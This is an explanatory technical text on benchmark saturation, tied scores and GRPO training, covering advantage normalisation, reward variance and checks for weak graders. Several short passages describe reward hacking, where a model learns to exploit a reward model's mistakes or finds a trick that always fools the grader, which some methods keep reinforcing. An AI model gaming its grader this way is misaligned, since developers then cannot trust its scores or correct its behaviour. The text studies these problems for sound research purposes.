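The measures above describe how well a test separates a whole group of models, but for a benchmark in current use, it matters more whether the test separates the best ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but still have room to rise, the benchmark is stagnant. Noise or an insensitive benchmark can cause stagnation, which may end when a new kind of model appears.

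Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the first and fifth scores are equal, 0.37 if they are one standard error apart, and 0.02 at 1.96 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high and values of 0.9 or more very high.

The study covered 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, and very high in 14. The share with high or very high saturation rose from 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks curated by experts tended to be less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did so.

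The index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% get the same value as five tied at 99%. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) plots the index against the top scores. Highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the lower scores to the subjectivity of writing, but a judge that cannot tell good writing from excellent writing would produce the same pattern.

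The standard error in the index is also unusual. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items, n, with an "effective" number, which by default is the square root of n. They did not want the largest benchmarks to dominate the results, since their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand.

The choice can change a benchmark's rating by two categories. Take a benchmark of 400 items on which the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90%. The default treats it as a test of 20 items, so the standard error of the gap is 9.0 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95 (very high). With all 400 items, the standard error is 2.0 points, R is 0.99 and the index is 0.38 (moderate). An unpaired test finds no significant difference in either case.

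On larger benchmarks, the default can even label a clear difference as saturation. With 10,000 items, its standard error is ten times as large as the one from the usual formula, so a gap of almost six ordinary standard errors (about 2.5 points for models near 90%) would still give an index of 0.7.

The paper's own sensitivity table shows which of its conclusions survive a change of settings:

| Change from the default | Rank correlation between the 60 benchmarks' indices | Benchmarks that stay in the same category |
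|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Effective number of items fixed at 1 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Effective number of items equal to n | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks is fairly stable, so the index is a reasonable way to compare how saturated they are. The categories are much less stable. With the full n, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stay in the same category. Increasing the effective number of items can only lower the index, so the other 49 must all have moved to less saturated categories. Akhtar and colleagues report that most moved to a neighbouring category, but the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on where the cutoff is set.

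Related items justify some reduction in n. In Kotawala's figures for MMLU-Pro, with items grouped by subject, the typical comparison had an effective size of about 6,400 items, and the worst affected had about 380. The default uses the square root of n, which is 110 for MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items, so it looks too severe for that benchmark. The index also misses the precision that a paired comparison would add, because it works from published averages.

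Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but part of this effect comes from the formula, because a larger n reduces the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap.

### A near-tie at the top

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Other comparisons from the same month disagreed on which was better. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its own combined index in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), although they considered it poor at software engineering.

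Some of this disagreement could be noise. If the 206 tasks were pass/fail and both models passed about half, an unpaired test would need a gap of nearly 10 points to show a significant difference. But adding more tasks of the same kinds might not make the rankings agree, because the indices cover different work. On Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6.2 Astra led in robotics (79 to 75) and in building interactive 3D scenes, while Fable 5.2 led in factual knowledge.

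Two models can also get similar overall scores by being good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared earlier versions of the two models on Epoch's scale. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Someone choosing a model for programming would learn more from the software engineering scores, even if the overall scores were tied.

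A strict pass mark can also hide differences. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so by that criterion alone they all tie.

### When the grader causes the gap or the tie

A significance test takes the grader's verdicts as given. In the worked example, suppose B correctly answered 20 of the 60 items that only A passed, but an answer checker rejected those answers because of their format. Each model would then have 40 items that only it answered correctly, so the two would be equally accurate, but the paired test would still give z = 2.0. With ten times as many items and the same rate of faulty rejections, z would rise to 6.3, making the false difference look more convincing.

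A weak grader can also make a clear difference look like a tie. With 1,000 items, the earlier pair of models, with true pass rates of 80% and 70%, would have an unpaired z of 5.2 under a perfect grader but only 1.4 under the very lenient one. Two equally good models produce a z at least that far from zero about 15% of the time, so a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether the models are equally good or differ but were graded too leniently.

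## What happens in training when all responses get the same score?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters set the probability of each possible next token. A grader scores each finished response, and this score serves as the reward. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more probable.

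A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so training methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. The result is the response's advantage. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO saves that computation by using the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

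### GRPO step by step

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the training library TRL, describes the method. For each prompt, the software goes through five steps:

1. It samples G responses from the current model.
2. The grader gives each response a reward, r.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the advantage.
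5. It raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the advantage formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight responses are right and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so GRPO can favour some responses only by disfavouring others.

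If all eight responses are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage has a numerator of 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight are wrong, the numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group's rewards don't change the model. The same happens when eight excellent essays all score 0.9 or eight poor ones all score 0.2.

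A tied group can still affect training through other terms of the objective. GRPO's original objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and in a tied group only that penalty remains. It pulls the model back towards its starting point, whatever the quality of the responses. Hugging Face describes leaving the penalty out as common practice and sets its weight to zero by default, so a tied group then contributes nothing to the update.

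By the time the responses get identical scores, the software has already spent time generating them. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that generating responses took up about half of each training step.

### A hundredth of a point can count as a success

A near-tie has a very different effect from an exact tie. Suppose seven responses score 0.90 and one scores 0.91. The top response is only 0.00875 above the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0033 gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as one right answer would get among seven wrong ones.

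| Scores of the eight responses | Standard deviation | Top advantage | Top advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven at 0.90, one at 0.91 | 0.0033 | 2.65 | 0.009 |
| Seven at 0, one at 1 | 0.331 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| Four at 0, four at 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The size of the gap cancels out of the formula. Whenever one response stands above seven equal ones, its advantage is the square root of 7. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which gives 2.47 in both cases.)

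He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the total strength of a group's advantages. With σ as the standard deviation and ε as the tiny constant in the denominator, it is:

sum of squared advantages = Gσ² / (σ + ε)²

For eight responses, the sum is close to 8 as long as σ is much larger than ε, and it falls to 0 when σ is 0. GRPO therefore produces a full-strength training signal from almost any difference in scores, but none from an exact tie. If the grader gives decimal scores, even tiny fluctuations in them can drive training.

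If the eight responses are equally good and the grader's noise is unrelated to their content, the updates point in random directions and partly cancel over many groups, but the effects of a slight, consistent preference add up. For example, a grader that adds 0.01 for a cheerful opening would push the model towards cheerful openings at full strength whenever the responses were otherwise equal.

Noise also affects groups whose responses really differ in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge whose scores contain random errors and shows that responses near the group's average are the most likely to receive an advantage with the wrong sign. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 in a group of eight, a response whose true quality is 0.01 above the average gets a negative advantage about 30% of the time. For a response 0.04 above the average, this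 happens less than 2% of the time.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SetGRPO*, tested this kind of noise. They saved groups of responses from a training run with Qwen3.5-9B, had the same grader score each group twice against its rubric, and compared the updates that the two sets of scores would produce. A change in one response's score shifted the advantages of the whole group, because each advantage is calculated from the group's mean and standard deviation. In some cases, the two updates pointed in opposing directions.

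In the earlier near-tie, changing one score by 0.02 reverses the entire update. If the response that scored 0.91 gets 0.89 the second time, its advantage goes from 2.65 to −2.65, and the advantages of the other seven go from −0.38 to 0.38.

Huang and colleagues score responses twice to estimate how much a group's advantages might change if the grader scored it again. Their method shrinks updates that might reverse and drops the riskiest groups. It had the highest average score across ten benchmarks among the training methods they compared. But it measures whether the grader agrees with itself, so it misses mistakes that the grader repeats.

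### With or without the division

Removing step 4 prevents near-ties from becoming large advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this change under the name Dr. GRPO because the division gives some questions more weight than others. Under pass/fail grading with eight responses, the division raises the weight of a group with one success by a modest factor of 1.51 relative to a group with four. On a fine scale the factor has no fixed limit, and in the table it is about 150 for the group with scores of 0.90 and 0.91.

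*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes models trained to recommend items, with rewards based on how many people had named each item. Because advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, a group's only hit earned the same advantage whether one of 40 people had named the item or all 40 had. One run with Llama-3.2-3B broke down after about 850 steps. The paper calls this a worst case, and the same division improved results in another setup with a smaller model.

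As a compromise, Hugging Face offers the option to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.3, the response that scored 0.91 would have an advantage of about 0.03. None of these choices helps with an exact tie, because the numerator is still zero.

### How often groups tie

He and colleagues call this problem advantage collapse and measure it as the share of groups whose scores have a standard deviation of practically zero. They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, with eight responses per problem. The share was between 28% and 45%. The paper describes these figures as shares of training batches, but its formula counts groups within a batch.

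Nie and colleagues, whose training run had ties in 69% of groups, call the same problem gradient starvation. The gradient is the direction in which training changes the parameters. In two training runs by Le and colleagues, tied groups made up from roughly 30% to 99% of a batch. Ties were most common at the start, when the model failed on many problems every time, and near the end, when it solved many of them every time.

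A lenient grader can make the ties seen late in training appear sooner, because scores reach the maximum before the responses stop improving. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps and found that advantages clustered near zero as training went on, most strongly on inputs with an average reward close to 1.

Training libraries automatically record how often all responses in a group get the same score. TRL logs this as "frac_reward_zero_std", the fraction of samples whose group has a reward standard deviation of zero. Hugging Face attributes a zero standard deviation to a lack of diversity, with all answers correct or all incorrect. *Training Metrics*, part of the documentation for verl-omni, a library for training image generators and similar models, describes an equivalent statistic. It treats a value that stays above 0.5 as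 a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty. A grader that misses real differences between responses would produce the same reading, but neither explanation mentions this.

In 245 training runs compared by He and colleagues, the rate of advantage collapse early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, and larger models tend to produce fewer ties and score higher. Much of the correlation could therefore exist even if ties did no harm.

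A lower share of tied groups does not always mean better training. In the version submitted for review, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports runs at different sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0.9, only 5% of groups tied early in training and final accuracy was 54%, compared with 30% and 66% at 0.3. The higher temperature made responses more random, which reduced ties without improving what the model learned.

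### Why an accurate grader is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. A reward model that scores a good response 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks the pair correctly, as does one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this difference affects the speed of training. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across the responses the model is likely to write to a prompt. Their first theorem states that if the average reward variance is low at the start, training takes a long time to raise the expected reward by any given amount. This holds for both the reward model's scores and the true quality they are meant to reflect.

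In the theorem, the minimum time is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The proof first shows that low variance makes the gradient small. It then shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly, so the model stays near its starting point for a long time.

Two further theorems draw out the consequences:

- A perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at improving the true quality of responses, while a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast. The fast one needs to give a much higher score to one very good response, even if it orders all the others badly.
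- The best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another. If a reward model singles out a response that only the first language model is likely to write, the second sees almost no variation in its scores.

All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses. The first theorem covers language models that generate text token by token, while the other two cover a simplified model with a separate parameter for every possible response.

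The theorems also concern plain reward maximisation, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does. Dividing enlarges small differences in reward, which can offset low variance, but it enlarges the grader's noise by the same factor.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained the language model with each.

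| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with differences reduced | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with reduced differences ordered every pair correctly, but it improved the model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow.

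High variance did not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, using reward models published by other developers, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own scores but not in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gains in true reward better than either alone (0.94). With longer training, improvement under an imperfect reward can also stop sooner or reverse, because the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

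How much variance matters also depends on how the reward model is used. A developer who samples several responses and keeps the best only needs the reward model to rank them correctly, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that purpose. The same model can be nearly useless for training if its scores barely vary.

### Discarding tied groups

The simplest remedy for ties is to leave out the tied groups. *DAPO* (2025) trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong response. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), the software keeps sampling new prompts until it has enough such groups to fill a batch. If 69% of groups tie, it has to sample more than three groups, on average, for each one it keeps.

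Le and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with filtering on Qwen3-8B-Base. Ordinary GRPO reached 83.0% on MATH-500. With the same number of sampled responses, filtering reached only 68.2%, probably because it left fewer groups and therefore fewer updates. With the same number of updates, which took roughly three to five times as many responses, filtering reached 85.0%.

*Reinforce-Ada* points out that filtering removes most of the hardest and easiest prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. The model then gets little training on problems that are slightly too hard for it.

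Filtering does no direct harm when a grader's error caused the tie. For example, if an exact-match checker rejects eight correct answers of 0.5 because the key has 1/2, DAPO discards the group. But this will happen every time, so the model may never learn from problems whose answers it writes in a form the checker rejects. If the checker accepts eight solutions of very different quality, DAPO discards solutions that a better grader could have scored differently.

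Random grading errors cause the opposite problem, because they let groups through the filter that should have been removed. Suppose a model always solves half of its prompts and solves each of the others 50% of the time, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of right answers. With eight answers per group, about a third of the groups from the prompts that the model always solves will contain at least one false rejection and pass the filter. These make up about a quarter of all the groups that DAPO keeps. If the grader rejects only one of the eight right answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

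### Rewarding or penalising the whole group

Other methods train on a tied group as if its shared score were correct. If all the responses passed, training makes them all more likely, and if all failed, it makes them all less likely.

Nie and colleagues tested the simplest version, called Sign, which gives every passing response an advantage of 1 and every failing response an advantage of −1, without subtracting the group mean. They prove that when every response in a group fails, making those responses less likely raises the chance that at least one of the next G responses will pass, as long as the model has some chance of success.

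They trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with each method. The table shows average accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Four responses per prompt | Eight responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| GRPO with group mean and standard deviation | 28.4% | 81.7% |
| Sign | 73.8% | 85.8% |

The results fit the idea that ties were depriving GRPO of training signal, since larger groups produce fewer ties. But among the models trained with groups of eight responses, Sign did slightly worse than GRPO on MATH-500 (29.3% versus 32.3%, with three runs each).

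The grading may also account for part of the improvement. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in a separate test on 200 of the questions, which used random sampling and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. The main training runs limited responses to 256 tokens. The difference in accuracy suggests that many of the early failures were sound solutions that ran out of space or gave the final answer in the wrong format. The model may have learned mainly to write shorter answers in the expected format, which is useful but differs from learning mathematics.

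RL-ZVP, the method that Le and colleagues propose, varies the push from token to token. It uses the entropy H of each token, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it chose that token:

all right: advantage = α × H

all wrong: advantage = −α × (highest H in the response − H)

The constant α sets the overall strength. Tokens where the model was least certain are often turning points in the reasoning, so they get the largest increase when every response in the group is right. When every response is wrong, they get the smallest penalty, so that the model can still explore other paths from those points. Groups with mixed results go through ordinary GRPO.

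RL-ZVP beat GRPO on all six mathematics benchmarks with both models tested. With Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 89.7% on MATH-500 and from 49.6% to 58.2% on OlympiadBench. RL-ZVP also beat filtering on most benchmarks when filtering had three to five times as many responses, though filtering did better in a few comparisons with the smaller model.

AVSPO, proposed by He and colleagues, adds invented scores called virtual rewards to a tied group. These don't correspond to actual responses, and the method uses them only to calculate the mean and standard deviation. If all the real rewards are 1, the virtual ones are spread between 0 and 1, and if all are 0, they are spread between 0 and 0.1. The more groups in the batch tie, the more virtual rewards the method adds.

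If 55% of groups tie, the formula adds six virtual rewards to a tied group of eight. If all eight responses are right, the mean falls to 0.79 and each response has an advantage of 0.73. If all eight are wrong, the mean rises to 0.025 and each has an advantage of −0.73. The advantages are equal in size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the virtual rewards.

All eight responses still have the same advantage, so AVSPO gives the software no information about which is better. Its effect on a tied group is close to that of Sign with a smaller push.

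He and colleagues report that AVSPO cut the collapse rate to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO. The accuracy gains are more meaningful, because virtual rewards can formally break a tie without separating any real responses. But in the version of *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* submitted for review, five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K after AVSPO than before any training. The largest model fell from 89.2% to 77.4%, although ordinary GRPO lowered it further, to 71.8%.

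A grading error does more damage under Sign, RL-ZVP and AVSPO than under GRPO or DAPO. If the checker rejects eight correct answers of 0.5, all three methods make that answer less likely. The model may learn to write 1/2 instead, but it may also move towards wrong answers. If a lenient grader accepts eight wrong answers, the three methods make the mistake more likely.

The risk grows if the model finds a trick that always fools the grader. GRPO stops reinforcing the trick once every response uses it, because all the responses in each group then get the same score, but Sign keeps reinforcing it at full strength. A developer who wants to train on these shared scores therefore needs good evidence that the grader is right when a whole group passes or fails, which is a stricter requirement than being right on average.

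### Adding rubric scores

Another approach is to look for differences that the first grader did not measure. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ARBOR* for search agents, which are models that answer questions by running a series of web searches. The basic reward compares the words of the final answer with a reference answer, so two agents that reach the same answer receive the same reward, even if one used a few well-chosen searches and the other took many detours.

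ARBOR builds rubrics for the search process during training. A language model compares the most successful attempt in a group with the least successful one and with the runner-up, and writes down what the model did in the better attempt. ARBOR keeps a draft rubric only if its scores vary within the group and correlate with the basic reward. It merges the remaining drafts into general rules, such as when to stop searching, and later removes rules that stop separating attempts or stop agreeing with the basic reward.

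A judge model then uses two of these rules at a time to compare pairs of attempts. ARBOR subtracts the group's mean from the resulting scores, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the basic reward. Tied groups can't produce new rules because they contain no success to compare with a failure, but the judge can still use existing rules to rank their attempts.

The table shows the share of groups in which every attempt had the same reward.

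| Model | Basic reward only | With rubric scores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 32% |

The rubrics distinguished between attempts in 54% to 61% of the groups where every answer was wrong, but in only 18% to 31% of those where every answer was right. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rules being drawn from successes and failures, which makes them less suited to comparing two successes.

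ARBOR's average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's and 3.5 to 4.4 points higher than DAPO's. The judge model Qwen3-Plus scored both the training attempts and the test answers, which could favour ARBOR. Under exact matching against reference answers, the gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points. A check with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed the same trend as Qwen3-Plus's scores.

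More varied scores do not guarantee better training. When Liu and colleagues replaced the shared rules with a fixed rubric for each question, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points lower than it did with ordinary GRPO. Multiplying the rubric scores by 0.1 provides only limited protection against the judge's influence in a tied group. If the software divides by the group's standard deviation, that factor cancels out, and the judge's preferences count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers would.

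ARBOR can recover a real difference between responses if the first grader's scale was too coarse or if it scored only the final answer. It helps less if the first grader is wrong, because that grader's scores determine which attempts are used to create the rubrics and which rubrics are kept. If the first grader penalises correct answers in unexpected wording, for example, a rubric that favours the expected wording will correlate well with its scores and be kept, and ARBOR would then repeat the error when breaking ties.

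## How can a weak grader be told from equally good answers?

If eight responses to a prompt all score 9 out of 10, they may be equally good, or the grader may have missed the differences between them. A tester can't tell which from the scores alone. The table lists six further checks in a practical order. Most test the grader or rule out simple faults, and only blind regrading examines the quality of the tied responses.

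| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the tied scores | Top of the scale | Good answers, easy prompts or a lenient grader |
| | Bottom of the scale | Poor answers, hard prompts or a strict grader |
| | One middle value on many prompts | A default value or an undecided judge |
| Text of the responses | Identical | The tie is correct |
| | Different | Little, since different texts can be equally good |
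| Known-difference test | Damaged copies score lower | The grader detects defects of that kind and size |
| | Damaged copies tie with the originals | A tie is weak evidence of equal quality |
| Constant or empty answer | Scores as high as real responses | The grader or its software ignores the content |
| | Scores much lower | The grader meets a minimum standard |
| Blind regrading of some ties | Differences that matter | The original grader missed them |
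| | No such differences | The responses are probably equally good for this purpose |
| Repeated grading | Scores vary | Chance decides some ties and small gaps |
| | Scores stay the same | The grader is consistent but may be consistently wrong |

### Scores and texts

Answers that all get the lowest score can be equally good even when that score is wrong. If an answer checker rejects eight correct answers because of their format, a perfect grader would also give them equal scores, only higher ones. The tester should fix the checker but shouldn't count the tie as a failure to detect a difference in quality.

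Ties in the middle of the scale are a reason to check the grader's raw output, because a program may have filled in a default score. Middling scores can be unreliable even when the software works. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a judge model scored responses for accuracy, and a second judge regraded 2,800 of them without seeing the first judge's scores. The second judge agreed with 91% of the high ratings but only 46% of the middling ones. It rated 37% of the middling responses higher and 17% lower.

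The next step is to compare the texts. If all eight answers are identical, they should tie and no further grading is necessary, but if they differ, the tie remains unexplained.

### RACE, an automated version

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, automate these comparisons of scores and texts during training. Their method, RACE, trains a single model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts and to write the rubric for each prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores the answers against the rubric and is not trained.

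RACE sorts each group of eight responses in two steps:

1. It checks whether the scores are too similar. At the start of training, this means a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, or practically equal scores in at least 70% of the response pairs. The software adjusts both limits as training goes on.
2. If the scores are too similar, it checks whether the texts are too. It calculates the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, and the average distance between the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing their meaning. If both are low, the group is "diversity-collapsed". Otherwise it is "rubric-failed".

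RACE uses ordinary GRPO to train on groups with sufficiently varied scores and leaves the other groups out of that training. If a group was left out because its rubric failed, RACE uses it to train the model to write better rubrics.

All eight scores were identical in 24.5% of the 32,653 groups that the paper analyses. The shared score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of those ties and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. Chen, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the rubrics had stopped separating responses because every response met all the criteria.

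Every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups. The figures imply that about 31% of these high-scoring groups tied, compared with under 5% of the rest. This pattern would appear if the rubrics had become too easy, but also if the answers had become equally good.

RACE's text comparison cannot distinguish a weak grader from equally good answers. Eight correct answers to a simple factual question can use different words and deserve the same score, yet RACE would label the group rubric-failed. The label rules out only one other explanation for the tie, that the texts were similar, and the paper doesn't show that the tied answers differed in quality.

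RACE may not even rule out similar texts. If a text never repeats a three-word sequence, 12.5% of the three-word sequences in eight exact copies of it are distinct. That is above the 5% limit the paper lists, so RACE would label eight exact copies rubric-failed unless the text repeated itself heavily.

Exact ties also cause a problem in rubric training. RACE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a rubric-failed group and rewards new rubrics for widening the gap between them. If all scores are equal, a fixed rule decides which response counts as highest and which as lowest, without regard to quality, and RACE still rewards rubrics for preferring the first. The effect was probably limited, because only 5.23% of the training pairs in the paper's diagnostic sample were nearly tied.

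There is indirect evidence that some rubric-failed groups contained real differences. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge prefers the better response, the model's rubrics scored 49.2 when training used rubric-failed groups and 47.9 when it used randomly chosen groups instead. The gain is small and doesn't show how many of the ties the rubrics caused.

### Known-difference tests

A known-difference test checks whether a grader detects a defect that the tester has added to an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare rubrics for medical advice. The test started with reference answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4.1 then made a copy of each answer with exactly one clinically important defect, such as a missing warning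 sign, the wrong level of urgency or unfounded reassurance.

GPT-4.1 also acted as the judge. It scored each pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority result counted. The study reports several measures:

- A win means that the reference answer scored higher, a loss means that the damaged copy did, and a tie means equal scores.
- The mean score difference is the reference answer's score minus the copy's, averaged over all pairs.
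- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, estimates the probability that the better answer ranks higher. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

The loss rates below are what remains after wins and ties.

| Rubric | Win | Tie | Loss | Mean difference (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 0.83 | 0.794 |
| Same general criteria for every question | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% | 1.88 | 0.920 |
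| Written by GPT-4o for each question | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 4.97 | 0.975 |
| Written for each question from retrieved medical sources | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 8.66 | 0.977 |

The judge rarely preferred the damaged copy, but it usually rated the two answers as equal. Even with the best rubric, it tied 61.8% of pairs in which one answer had a serious defect. If half of all pairs contained such a defect and pairs of equally good answers always tied, a tie would lower the probability of a defect only from 50% to 38%.

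An AUROC of 0.977 doesn't show how often the rubric ties. If ties counted as half a win, the best rubric's win and tie rates would give an AUROC of only 0.69. The published figure may come from scores averaged over the six runs, since these averages can differ slightly even when most runs tie. Testers should report the tie rate alongside the AUROC.

The mean score difference is also hard to compare across rubrics, because it depends on how many points each rubric awards. The general rubric has 13 points, while one example of the rubrics written from medical sources has 69 positive points. The mean differences of 1.88 and 8.66 points are about 14% and 13% of these totals. The rise in points is therefore poor evidence of sharper grading, and the higher win rate is better evidence.

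### Choosing the size of the defect

Large defects make the test too easy. Landesberg compared a judge's scores with reference scores, first for similar responses only and then with deliberately unhelpful ones added. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of untied pairs the judge ordered correctly rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. Yet the judge had become no better at separating similar responses, which it must do when a group of responses ties.

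A better test is to grade several copies of a response, each with a larger defect than the last, and find the smallest defect that lowers the score. *BabelJudge* (2026) offers ready-made defects, including cutting off the end of a response, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers and removing names. Some have adjustable severity.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) added defects of varying severity to computer programs. All four judges deducted more for worse defects, but the correlation was modest (0.25 to 0.37). The most visible defect, a reversed arithmetic operation, lowered scores by 0.67 to 0.87, and the judges' reactions had levelled off by that point. A test using only this defect would have made all four judges look highly sensitive.

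Severity should reflect how important the error is, not how much text was changed. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic scoring methods for radiology reports at five levels of severity. The lowest two levels contained harmless changes of wording and trivial factual errors. The third contained one clinically important error, the fourth several such errors, and the fifth outright contradictions.

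Scores should have fallen as the errors became more serious, but reports with one important error scored higher than those with trivial slips, and reports with contradictions scored higher than those with several errors. The trivial slips often involved more rewriting, while an important error could change only a few words, such as those naming the affected part of the lung. Each level had only four reports, but every method showed both reversals.

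The test also needs harmless edits as controls, because a grader that marks down every edited copy would otherwise pass. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines changes that should alter the verdict with changes in layout, wording and length that should not. *MAWILE* (2026) ran similar tests and found that more accurate judges were often better at detecting real damage but not always better at ignoring irrelevant changes.

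The most useful defect to add to an answer when diagnosing ties is the smallest one that would matter to the people using the answers. If the grader misses it, the tied responses could differ by that much. Even if the grader reliably detects it, they could still differ in some way the tester didn't think to test.

### A constant or empty answer

The tester can also submit the same answer to every prompt, such as a blank, "I don't know" or a well-written response to an unrelated question. If that answer scores as high as the tied responses, the grader is probably ignoring the content of the answers, or the software is replacing the grader's scores.

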